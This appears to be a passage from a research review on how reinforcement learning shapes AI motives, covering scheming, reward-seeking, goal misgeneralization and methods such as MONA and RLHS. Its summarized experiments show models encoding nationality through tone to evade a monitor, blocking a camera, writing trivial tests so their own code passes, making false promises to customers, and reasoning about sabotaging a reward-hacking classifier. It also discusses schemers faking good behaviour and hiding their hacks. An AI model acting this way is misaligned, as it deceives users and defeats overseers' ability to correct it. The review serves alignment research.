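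Varied training might also give a model separate specialists for different environments. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* (2026) argues that this depends on whether the model can easily tell its training environments apart and whether the same machinery works in all of them. A single disposition can be enough if one mechanism works everywhere, but if the environments are easy to distinguish and reward conflicting traits, the model may learn a specialist for each and a switch between them. A commenter pointed out that the model would need the switch only if training alternated between environments, and the author replied that developers may well alternate between reinforcement learning and imitation. A model with such a switch could behave well throughout an evaluation and differently elsewhere, without having one motive that explains both.

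### Choosing among motives that score the same

The most common objection to arguments from fitness is that they leave too many candidate motives. Mallen agrees. He compares his model to Bayesian inference, with fitness as the evidence and everything else that affects which motives a network learns as the prior. He expects powerful AIs to fall short of maximal fitness, so a motive with a large prior can keep a lot of influence even if it somewhat reduces reward.

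Even when two motives earn equal reward, their starting probabilities affect which one training selects. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that when two policies are tied for best, the one that starts out more likely keeps increasing its lead as long as a worse policy remains in the mixture. Suppose an agent fails 90% of the time, succeeds out of a wish to help 6% of the time and succeeds out of a wish for reward 4% of the time. By the time failures are down to 1%, the formula gives the wish to help about 91% and the wish for reward about 8%. Swapping the two starting percentages swaps the final ones. Geodesic simulated such a case with motives that lead to the same behavior in training and different behavior outside it. The runs were indistinguishable during training, but only the one that began with more of the good motive behaved well afterwards.

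So the motives a model has before reinforcement learning may strongly affect which ones training selects. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* holds that AI assistants behave in human-like ways by default, because of what they learn from predicting text. If that is right, a wish to do the job properly could start out much stronger than more alien motives. But pretraining could also favour bad motives. Anders and Alex, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* (March 2026), suggest that models may begin by seeking reward for every copy of themselves, because the texts they learn from describe an AI model as a single individual.

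Some considerations favour one family of motives over another regardless of the pretraining data. A single motive that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters than a long list of habits. A reward-seeker can also be faster than a schemer, because it can skip the step of reasoning that reward serves a distant goal. A schemer that never has occasion to act against its training may lose that extra reasoning through disuse and become a fitness-seeker. A reader asked why speed should be part of the prior, since slowness should matter only if it lowers reward. Mallen replied that this is true of some kinds of speed, but that a network's depth also limits how many steps it can compute in sequence, whatever the reward.

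Counting arguments favor schemers, because a vast number of long-term goals would lead an AI to play along with training, while only a few motives are about reward. A commenter objected that such arguments are invalid without an account of which networks training tends to produce. The objection is sound, because many goals can together be less likely than one motive. If each of a million long-term goals had a prior of one in a billion, their combined prior would be 0.1%, less than that of a single reward-seeking motive with a prior of 1%. Mallen's essay lists the counting argument among several considerations about priors but gives no such numbers, and nobody has measured them for a large language model.

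### Selection by developers, and change after training

Developers also select motives when they test a model before release and retrain it or hold it back if they dislike what they find. Mallen thinks this can help the intended motive, since an honest test would expose a plain reward-seeker. It could also favour schemers and influence-seekers, which have a reason to pass the tests. If developers keep adjusting training until the warning signs stop, they may end up with a motive that is merely harder to detect.

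Oliver Habryka, another commenter, thought the model's main omission was reflection, in which an AI thinks about its own motives and revises them. Mallen has since agreed that this might be the dominant cause of the motives AIs end up with. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) describes how reflection could change an AI's motives. An AI that wants reward may see little sense in pursuing it in deployment when none is available, and thinking about what to do instead could lead it to a more ambitious goal. One copy might then pass the goal to others through shared memory or further training, so the goal would need to arise only once.

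Learning after deployment is easier to fit into the model. When a reader asked about AIs that keep learning, Mallen answered that one can replace "influence in deployment" on the graph with influence at a particular time, and include whatever causes that influence up to then. Another reader thought the model had no good place for methods that shape motives through text, such as training an AI on documents about its own character. Mallen replied that much of this training uses reinforcement learning, and that he had drawn a causal graph so that it could include other kinds of selection.

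Mallen's larger concession is that an AI's motives may depend on the order of events in training. An AI that is caught using a crude hack early on may never try the subtle version that would have earned more reward, and that accident then shapes its later motives. If training is mostly like this, he says, asking which motives are fittest will not help much to predict which ones an AI has.

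## Rewarding consequences that come after an episode ends

The grader misses a wax apricot because it looks like a real one. It misses tomorrow's consequences because they have not happened yet when the developer computes the reward. The future is a special kind of latent state, since anyone can observe it by waiting, but training can't wait forever. If an episode ends at time T, an action at time t gets credit for

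Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗr_T

where γ is the discount factor. The sum has no term for anything after T. If two actions lead to the same rewards up to T, training favours neither, even if one of them ruins the following week. Even before T, discounting at 0.99 per step shrinks a loss of 10 that comes 390 steps later to less than 0.2.

Suppose the agent now picks its apricots from a tree. Breaking off a branch (action A) is quick and earns 1 today, but causes a loss of 10 tomorrow. Picking by hand (action B) is slower, earns 0.8 and does no damage. If the episode ends tonight, training favours A. Now suppose somebody inspects the tree tomorrow with probability p, and the developer subtracts any loss they find from the reward for the action that caused it. A then earns 1 − 10p on average, which is less than 0.8 if p is above 2%.

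Rare checks can therefore be enough when the later loss is large, but learning from them is slow. If p is 3%, A earns a reward of 1 in 97 of every 100 trials and −9 in the other three, for an average of 0.7. It takes about 300 trials of A for the standard error of this average to fall to 0.1, the size of A's shortfall. The checks must also be hard to predict. If the inspector looks only at branches near the path, an agent that knows this earns the most reward by breaking the others. Damage that shows up ten years later still has no effect on the reward.

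### Where an episode really ends

In *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether AIs might fake good behaviour in training to gain power, Joe Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is the unit that seems natural to the developer, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time after an action over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from January to the end of June, this span may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because no update depends on anything that happens after June.

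What a developer calls an episode can easily differ from the incentivized episode. Language models learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a developer might call each token an episode. But training rewards a model for early computations that help it predict later tokens, so the incentivized episode is longer than one token. Redwood Research prefers to define an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. By that definition, a model that does a task and then earns a separate reward for reporting its own mistakes has gone through two episodes, even if both are in the same transcript.

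Training can also take later consequences into account by estimating them. Many algorithms stop counting rewards at T but add an estimated value for the state the agent has reached by then. If that estimate is lower for a tree with broken branches, tomorrow's loss counts against what the agent does today. The Q-learning update adds such an estimate at every step.

The environment may also persist between episodes, so that if nobody repairs the tree overnight, the next episode begins with the damage. Even then, training does not necessarily teach the agent to spare the tree. Carlsmith considers an agent that each day can either take 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. If yesterday's agent gave, today's chooses between 10 and 11, and otherwise between 0 and 1. Taking the 1 leaves today's agent with 1 more either way. A basic policy-gradient algorithm compares actions within the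 day and does not reinforce whatever policy led to a good start, so the agent learns to take the 1. Carlsmith admits to some confusion about the details and recommends experiments.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had run such an experiment. Their agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
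|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. The researchers set the discount factor to zero so that the agent would pursue only its present reward, and they treated cooperation as a failure. An agent that cooperated was acting on what they call a hidden incentive, meaning an incentive in the environment that the algorithm was supposed to ignore.

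REINFORCE on its own almost never learned to cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring ones. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward was the same and each agent's own updates still took no account of the future. Selection between whole agents favours those that have set themselves up for a good score. It also favours cooperators when it happens after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is now benefiting from it.

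Q-learning failed in a different way, with no selection between agents. In three of five runs it settled at about 80–90% cooperation. It estimates each action's value by averaging the rewards that followed it, but those rewards also depend on the previous action, which an agent tends to repeat. If the previous action matches the current one 90% of the time, cooperating averages −0.1 and defecting −0.4, so cooperating looks better. If the previous action is equally likely to be either, cooperating averages −0.5 and defecting 0, so defecting looks better.

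Krueger and colleagues mostly removed the effect by moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that each inherited the results of another's actions. But with ten agents and selection at every step, up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. This method did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing people a type of article increased their interest in it. In that simulation, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and by a larger amount.

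These results come from tiny agents, but they show that a developer can't tell from the reward alone how late a consequence can come and still affect training. Developers who train several models and continue with the best one apply a slow version of the same selection, though Carlsmith thinks this may exert much weaker pressure than the training updates themselves. Correcting old rewards is also risky, because a model that cares about its recorded reward might then want to prevent anyone from ever editing the record. Carlsmith notes that this would give it a reason to hold on to power indefinitely.

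### Scoring an action before its results are in

Developers can reward later consequences by making episodes longer. But to train a model to maximise a company's profit over a year, they would have to wait a year for each reward, and Carlsmith points out that there isn't time for many such episodes. The alternative is to score the action immediately, using a proxy for its results.

A supervisor could predict consequences that come after the episode ends. If the supervisor thinks that a broken branch will cause a loss of 10 with probability q, the developer can reward A with 1 − 10q tonight. With perfect predictions, the updates would be the same as if the developer had waited to see the loss. Carlsmith still doesn't count tomorrow as part of the incentivized episode, because the update depends on the prediction and not on the loss. This matters if the agent can influence the prediction, for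 example by hiding the broken branch, which lowers q without saving any fruit.

Carlsmith thinks a supervisor's predictions might still teach a model to aim at long-term profit. If the supervisor judges well and is hard to manipulate, a model that tries to raise profit could score at least as well as one that studies the supervisor, since studying the supervisor takes effort. But predictions are usually less precise than outcomes. A supervisor may see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years without seeing whether it will also harm other people. Training then can't distinguish a goal that includes avoiding the harm from one that doesn't. The same problem arises when an evaluator sees only part of the present.

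### When a means earns its own reward

Predictions can also cause harm when they become part of the reward for a state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) distinguishes a state's reward, which is how good it is in itself, from its value, which includes what is likely to follow. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still choose them over ice cream to be healthy. An assistant that mistook the vegetables for the goal would cook more of them instead of looking for healthier ice cream.

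The main example has three states, which can be pictured as an orchard. The trees are usually bare, which gives a reward of 0. When they blossom, looking after them gives a reward of −1 per step. The agent can then keep the trees in blossom, or let the fruit ripen and harvest it for a large reward M, after which the trees are bare again. Suppose M is 100 and the trees stay bare for 100 steps on average. An agent that harvests earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

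Now suppose the reward function gives a reward of 5 for blossom instead of −1, because blossom leads to fruit. Harvesting then scores 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, but keeping the trees in blossom scores 5 at every step. The agent that maximizes this score never harvests, so its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

Marklund and colleagues proved that mixing even a small, fixed share of value into the reward leads to this outcome if the harvest is valuable enough and the wait for it is long enough. This mixing can easily happen by accident. When people compare two short clips for RLHF, they tend to consider what will happen after the clips end, but the standard method assumes that they judge only what is in the clips. In the extreme case, where each clip shows a single step and people judge it by the full value of the state it leads to, the method learns the value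 function and treats it as the reward.

The theorem about slight mixing covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems in tasks where the best states are hard to revisit and promising states are easy to stay in. Many tasks aren't like that, and rewarding progress often helps agents learn faster.

### Approving one step at a time

The orchard agent goes wrong because it can collect the credit for blossom again and again. An agent that considered only where its next step would leave it would harvest, because ripe fruit is worth more than blossom. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this kind of short-sightedness into a training method. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Instead of the whole return, the agent picks the action a in state s that maximizes only

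r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgment of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. An overseer who puts the chance of losing 10 from a broken branch above 2% would disapprove of A by enough to make B the better choice. The agent can learn long plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Within each task, both methods used the same feedback and differed only in the span of rewards that counted towards each action.

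In one task, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. Its first reward depends on whether the tests are correct, but not on how much of the problem they cover. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. This model scored highly in training but badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model scored lower in training but higher on the held-back tests.

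In another experiment, a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of their cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never penalised this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance hardly changed, and was about as good as possible without using nationality.

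The last task was a small grid world with two boxes, in which the agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, there was a planning horizon at which they did it well without blocking the camera.

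How the overseer arrived at the approval was crucial. In another loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen model make the final decision and used the result as the approval for the rewritten text. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because the frozen model responded to that tone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good beforehand. They rank several ways of producing approval. The safest but most restrictive is for overseers to predict how they would finish the task themselves. Next is using simulated outcomes, and last is using real outcomes, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

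An agent trained with MONA will also miss good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top Go players at first took for a blunder. MONA doesn't prevent single-step cheating, such as writing code that just returns the expected test answers or persuading the overseer that an action will turn out well. It removes a reason for training to produce multi-step cheating, but a model could still have long-term goals for other reasons.

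### Feedback after a simulated future

*RLHS* takes nearly the opposite approach and gives evaluators hindsight. In its example, a shopping assistant can see the products' features but the customer can't. If the assistant falsely says that two televisions have 8K resolution, a customer who needs it may give a high rating before finding out that neither does. In RLHS, a language model simulates what the customer buys and what happens next, and the evaluator sees this before giving feedback. The simulation can help even if it is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

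The researchers trained assistants on feedback from a simulated customer, given either immediately or after the simulated outcome. They then had 200 people each shop with one of the two assistants. Buying nothing gave a utility of 0, buying something unsuitable gave −1, and buying something suitable gave the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. People rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

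| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the ratings given before the outcome would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. The result is good evidence that looking a short way ahead can correct a signal that rewards false promises. But the simulation showed only whether the product met a stated requirement, so the feedback would not have reflected it if the television was going to break after two years.

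Farquhar and colleagues disagree with this approach for future, more capable systems. They regard the shopping assistant's flattery as single-step cheating, which better oversight could address, and their second loan experiment shows how feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step cheating. The two sets of results are compatible. Hindsight helped with the television because the outcome was a fact that the assistant couldn't alter, but it did harm with the loans because the outcome measure rewarded using nationality. The better method for a given task depends on whether people's predictions or the measured outcomes are easier to corrupt.

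### Goals that outlast the episode

Each of these methods gives later consequences some weight in training, either directly or through a proxy. A model might also come to care about later consequences that training gave no weight. Carlsmith discusses two explanations for how schemers, models that behave well in training for the sake of a later goal, could acquire that goal.

One reason a model might care about what happens after an episode ends is that goals have no time limit unless something adds one. A model that gets five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn to want the problem solved, and may still want that after the five minutes are up. A model that learns to collect gold coins may not know that other episodes exist, in which case "get gold coins" and "get gold coins in this episode" would lead to the same behaviour. Even a model that learns a limit may measure it in tokens or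 simulated steps, and it is unclear how many hours or days that would correspond to in the real world. Reflection could also turn a mix of impulses into a long-term goal, as it does for some people who study ethics.

But Carlsmith points out that training gives such goals no direct support and penalises them whenever they make the model do worse at its task. For example, the model loses reward if it spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem this century. Developers can test for long-term goals by offering the model fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and train it not to accept. This works best before the model understands that it is in training, because a model that understands this may turn down the offer to keep its goal. Reflection also need not lead to long-term goals, since many reflective people still care mostly about the near future.

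The other explanation is that a long-term goal can help a model get more reward during training. Suppose a model that is supposed to help with science is partly driven by curiosity, which sometimes lowers its reward. If its curiosity extended to the distant future, it might behave perfectly for now so that developers would leave it unchanged and it could pursue its curiosity later. Its reward would go up, so training might strengthen this long-term curiosity. In that case the goal wouldn't have to arise by coincidence, and training could produce one even if few goals had this effect.

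Carlsmith's main doubt is whether training could produce such a long-term goal. Gradient descent makes tiny changes, each of which has to improve the reward, and a slightly longer-lasting curiosity may not lead to any scheming that would improve it. He compares this to turning a man who wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting his synapse strengths. But he doesn't rule it out, since similar arguments that eyes could not have evolved were wrong, and networks have so many parameters that there may be a gradual path nobody has thought of. The change would also be easier if a weak long-term drive already existed and training only had to strengthen it.

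Under either explanation, the developer doesn't control which goal the model gets, as with the goals about paperclips and staples. The goal could be harmless. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model wants its developers to get raises and earns high reward because that helps them. Longer episodes don't give the developer control either. Carlsmith suspects that a model trained on month-long episodes is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained on five-minute episodes, because it has had more practice thinking ahead, but he calls part of this a hazy intuition.

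Anders and Alex suggest that models may begin by seeking reward for all their copies. They cite an experiment in which researchers asked a model to write instructions for a classifier that detects reward hacking. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier subtly, although nobody was going to use the classifier on that episode. Anders and Alex call this weak evidence because the researchers had trained the model to reward-hack.

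They expect stronger pressure against such motives when training episodes affect one another. For example, some developers train models to confess their reward hacks in a separate episode. A model that wants reward for all its copies may keep quiet so that developers don't fix the flaw, but it then misses the reward for confessing. This training could narrow the motive to the current episode or teach the model to hide it. For reward-seeking models in the near future, they tentatively put 55% on wanting reward only within the episode, 20% on wanting it beyond the episode without protecting that goal from training, and 25% on wanting it beyond the episode and protecting the goal.

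A direct test would have to distinguish models that want to please the grader as an end in itself from models that please the grader to serve a later goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (July 2026), by researchers who had measured how models respond to new beliefs about what graders prefer, acknowledges that their results fit both explanations. It proposes changing the model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over what it can achieve later. A model that pleases graders for its own long-term ends should care less about pleasing those it believes lack that power, while a model that simply wants to please them should behave the same.

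## Experiments with small agents whose goal and proxy coincide in training

When several goals fit an agent's training equally well, researchers cannot tell from theory which one the agent will acquire, but they can find out by experiment in a simulator. They choose the intended goal, make a proxy coincide with it throughout training, then separate the two and watch what the agent does.

### Coins, cheese and keys

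*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first such experiments. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The game keeps generating new levels, so the agent can't memorise a route, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the monsters and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

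The researchers built three other tests on the same principle:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

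In the last game, keys were scarce during training, so the agent did best by collecting every one. In the test, half of the keys were useless. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that choosing the yellow gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek the line rather than yellow objects.

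One training run can also produce more than one proxy. The CoinRun agent had a policy that learned to move right and a critic, trained to predict returns, that learned to assign high value to the end wall. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy moved the agent through it in all 114 trials.

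When Langosco and colleagues separated the goal from the proxy by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. Teaching an agent to seek the cheese was harder. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large. This is probably because an agent that heads for the corner loses little when the cheese is only a few squares away.

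### Following the wrong leader

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) described further cases in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In the most informative one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It earned a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed, received repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

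This agent's observations included its past rewards, so it had enough information to detect that following was a mistake. If training on a reward produced a goal about that reward by default, the agent should have stopped following. That it did not supports Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, at least for an agent this simple.

In another game, the agent earns a reward for apples and a penalty when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. In a 200-step test, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Unlike the orchard agent, which was rewarded for the means it treated as an end, this agent had a correct reward function and never earned anything for collecting shields. Training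 on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, was enough to fix the problem.

An agent's own actions can also create a situation where its goal and proxy differ. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees that grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent chopped so poorly that any improvement raised its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sparingly. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent permanently wiped out the trees.

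The same kind of error occurred without any reward. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of sums with two unknown numbers, in which the model had to ask the user for each unknown. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so we can't use the examples to estimate how common it is.

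### Predicting which proxy an agent will learn

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goal an agent would learn from training. They trained agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and gave most of them a second stage of training with a different object. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

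Nothing in training determined these choices, but they were consistent. The researchers gave each object a score, and in about 90% of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, so the agent's choice of the yellow gem does not reflect a general preference for colour.

Brown and Young explain the choices with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its features' values until their sum reaches a fixed target, and some features gain value faster than others.

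Suppose the target is 1 and shapes gain value four times as fast as colours. Training on red crosses gives "cross" a value of 0.8 and "red" a value of 0.2. Suppose a second stage then rewards black crosses. They are already worth 0.8, so training adds only 0.16 to "cross" and 0.04 to "black". The agent would still prefer a red cross, worth 1.16, to a black cross, worth 1, even though it has just been trained to reach black crosses.

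The real agents showed both effects. Values from the first stage persisted, and an existing value for a shared feature held back the learning of new ones. The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. It uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, and when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. All the agents had the same type of network and the same training algorithm.

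### Searching for the cases that matter

Training on a few cases where the intended goal and the proxy differ can correct an agent's goal, so a developer would like to find such cases and train on more of them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied a way to do this without knowing what the proxy is.

Ordinary training draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. Suppose 1% of the levels have the cheese away from the corner. An agent that heads for the corner scores 0 in those levels and the maximum of 1 in all the others, so it averages 0.99. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore leave this agent unchanged. The paper's first theorem generalizes this argument.

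The corner-seeking agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, averages only 0.01, but it is 1 in every level where the cheese is outside the corner. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimize that highest regret. The adversary would show the corner-seeking agent only levels where the cheese is outside the corner.

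The second theorem is that an agent within ε of the best result under this objective loses at most ε under any distribution of levels. This is easy to see if the agent can see the whole level, because some policy then plays every level perfectly. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0, and an agent within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every level.

In practice, the adversary is a list of levels. The simpler of the two algorithms that the researchers tested alternates between two steps:

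1. It draws new levels at random, lets the agent play them without learning, and adds those with the highest estimated regret to the list.
2. It trains the agent on levels from the list, updates their estimated regret, and drops those on which the agent now does well.

So a rare level with displaced cheese stays on the list, and the agent plays it repeatedly until it goes for the cheese. The more advanced algorithm, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the levels on the list, so one rare level can produce many similar ones.

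Both algorithms need a value for the best possible return in a level. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also used an "oracle" that works out the true maximum by solving the level.

With ordinary sampling, agents learned to find cheese outside the corner only when about 10% of training levels had it there. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. In a second game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, ordinary sampling needed about 1% of levels to have the two apart, and regret-based training again needed fewer. ACCEL with the oracle worked in all three games at every share tested above zero, down to 0.001%. It could work even at zero if its random changes could move the cheese out of the corner.

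In the third game, keys and chests, ordinary sampling also needed about 10%, and ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary sampling. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom gets a high return by luck, and the regret estimate based on its best past return is too low.

These results depend on the reward being correct in levels where the goal and proxy differ, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues state as an assumption. Displacing the coin in 2% of levels also worked because the reward still depended on reaching the coin. If a level contains a real apricot and a wax one that the grader cannot tell apart, an agent that serves the wax one gets the full reward. Its measured regret is then zero, so the adversary is not rewarded for choosing that level.

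If real apricots sometimes roll off the plate, the method does harm. An agent that serves real ones then gets less reward than it could, so its measured regret is highest in the levels where the grader is wrong. The adversary would choose those levels, which would train the agent to serve wax apricots.

### When a correct reward fails to teach the state

An agent can't have a goal about a state that it doesn't represent, and a correct reward doesn't guarantee that it will represent that state. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this with automata, simple machines that move between a few states as symbols arrive. One of them tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent gets to choose the next symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the symbol is random. The agent sees every symbol but never the machine's state, and it earns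 a reward of 1 if the number of 1s is even at the end.

Half the time, the agent controls the last symbol and can make the count even if it has kept track. The rest of the time, the count is equally likely to be even or odd. Perfect play therefore succeeds 75% of the time. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, which is 0.67 of the best possible rate.

In this experiment, the reverse of the wax apricot case, the reward depends on a hidden state that the agent could work out from what it has seen. Allchin measured how much reward the agent earned and whether a probe, a simple classifier, could read the state from the agent's network. A network of the same design that he trained directly on the state reached 100% accuracy, so if the agent failed to learn the state, the cause was its training, not the network's capacity.

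The training algorithm made a large difference. Allchin compared A2C, a relative of REINFORCE, with PPO, a stronger policy-gradient method:

| Task | Algorithm | Reward as a share of the best possible | Probe accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of 1s | A2C | 0.66 | 1 point |
| Even number of 1s | PPO | 0.79 | 13 points |
| Binary number divisible by 3 | A2C | 0.51 | 2 points |
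| Binary number divisible by 3 | PPO | 0.96 | 34 points |

With five times as much training, A2C largely caught up on divisibility by 3 but stayed at the level of random play on even and odd.

The agents' success also depended on whether the task was a permutation automaton. In these machines, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so the agent has to keep track of the whole history. The even-or-odd machine is a permutation automaton, but a machine that records only the latest symbol is not, because its next state doesn't depend on its current one. Allchin trained PPO agents on 153 new random automata, and they failed to learn the state in 86 of the 103 permutation automata but in only 20 of the other 50. He suggests they failed more often on permutation automata because later random symbols hide the effect of an early choice. In the even-or-odd machine, a single random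 symbol makes even and odd equally likely whatever the agent did before, so the final reward gives no information about whether the earlier choice was good.

Allchin made the observations more informative on a counter with five states by adding a signal that revealed the state 10% of the time and was otherwise noise. Probe accuracy rose from 14 to 38 points above guessing, and to 47 when the agent also had to predict the signal. A developer who can't improve the reward may therefore still be able to improve how well the agent represents the state by giving it better observations.

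Agents rarely did well without knowing the state. Of the 106 automata whose state the agents failed to learn, they earned at least 85% of the best possible reward on only two. But unlike CoinRun, these tasks had no built-in proxy. Knowing the state did not guarantee success. In a task where the symbols had to end in 1000, the probe scored 62 points above guessing, but the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward.

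### Keeping several goals in play

When no reward covers the cases that would distinguish between goals, a system can learn several goals that fit its training instead of one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) applies this approach to classifiers. Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. The network has two outputs, and both must label these photographs correctly. On new, unlabelled photographs, training pushes the two outputs to be statistically independent, because if it rewarded disagreement, one output could simply give the opposite of the other's answer. One output may then sort by animal and the other by background, and a single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert shows which to keep. In tests where the misleading feature had always matched the label in training, this method did better with four labels from the new situation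 than two ordinary fine-tuning methods did with 128.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the game *CoinRun*. Their agent first learned from levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward. An algorithm produced two hypotheses about what had been rewarded: getting the coin, or reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at a picture of success under each hypothesis and chose the correct one.

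| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Pursues both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Pursues the hypothesis that a person chose | 71.70% |

The agent that pursued both hypotheses improved without any feedback about the distinguishing cases. An apricot agent could do the same if it can feel the difference between fruit and wax. A real apricot satisfies both "real apricot" and "looks like an apricot", so an agent that pursues both would serve the real one. This fails when the two goals compete, for instance if real apricots tend to roll off the plate. It also requires the intended goal to be among the hypotheses. Armstrong and colleagues' algorithm is proprietary, and the paper gives few details of how it arrives at its two hypotheses. The person's choice added another six points, but nobody could make that choice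 between a real apricot and a perfect copy.

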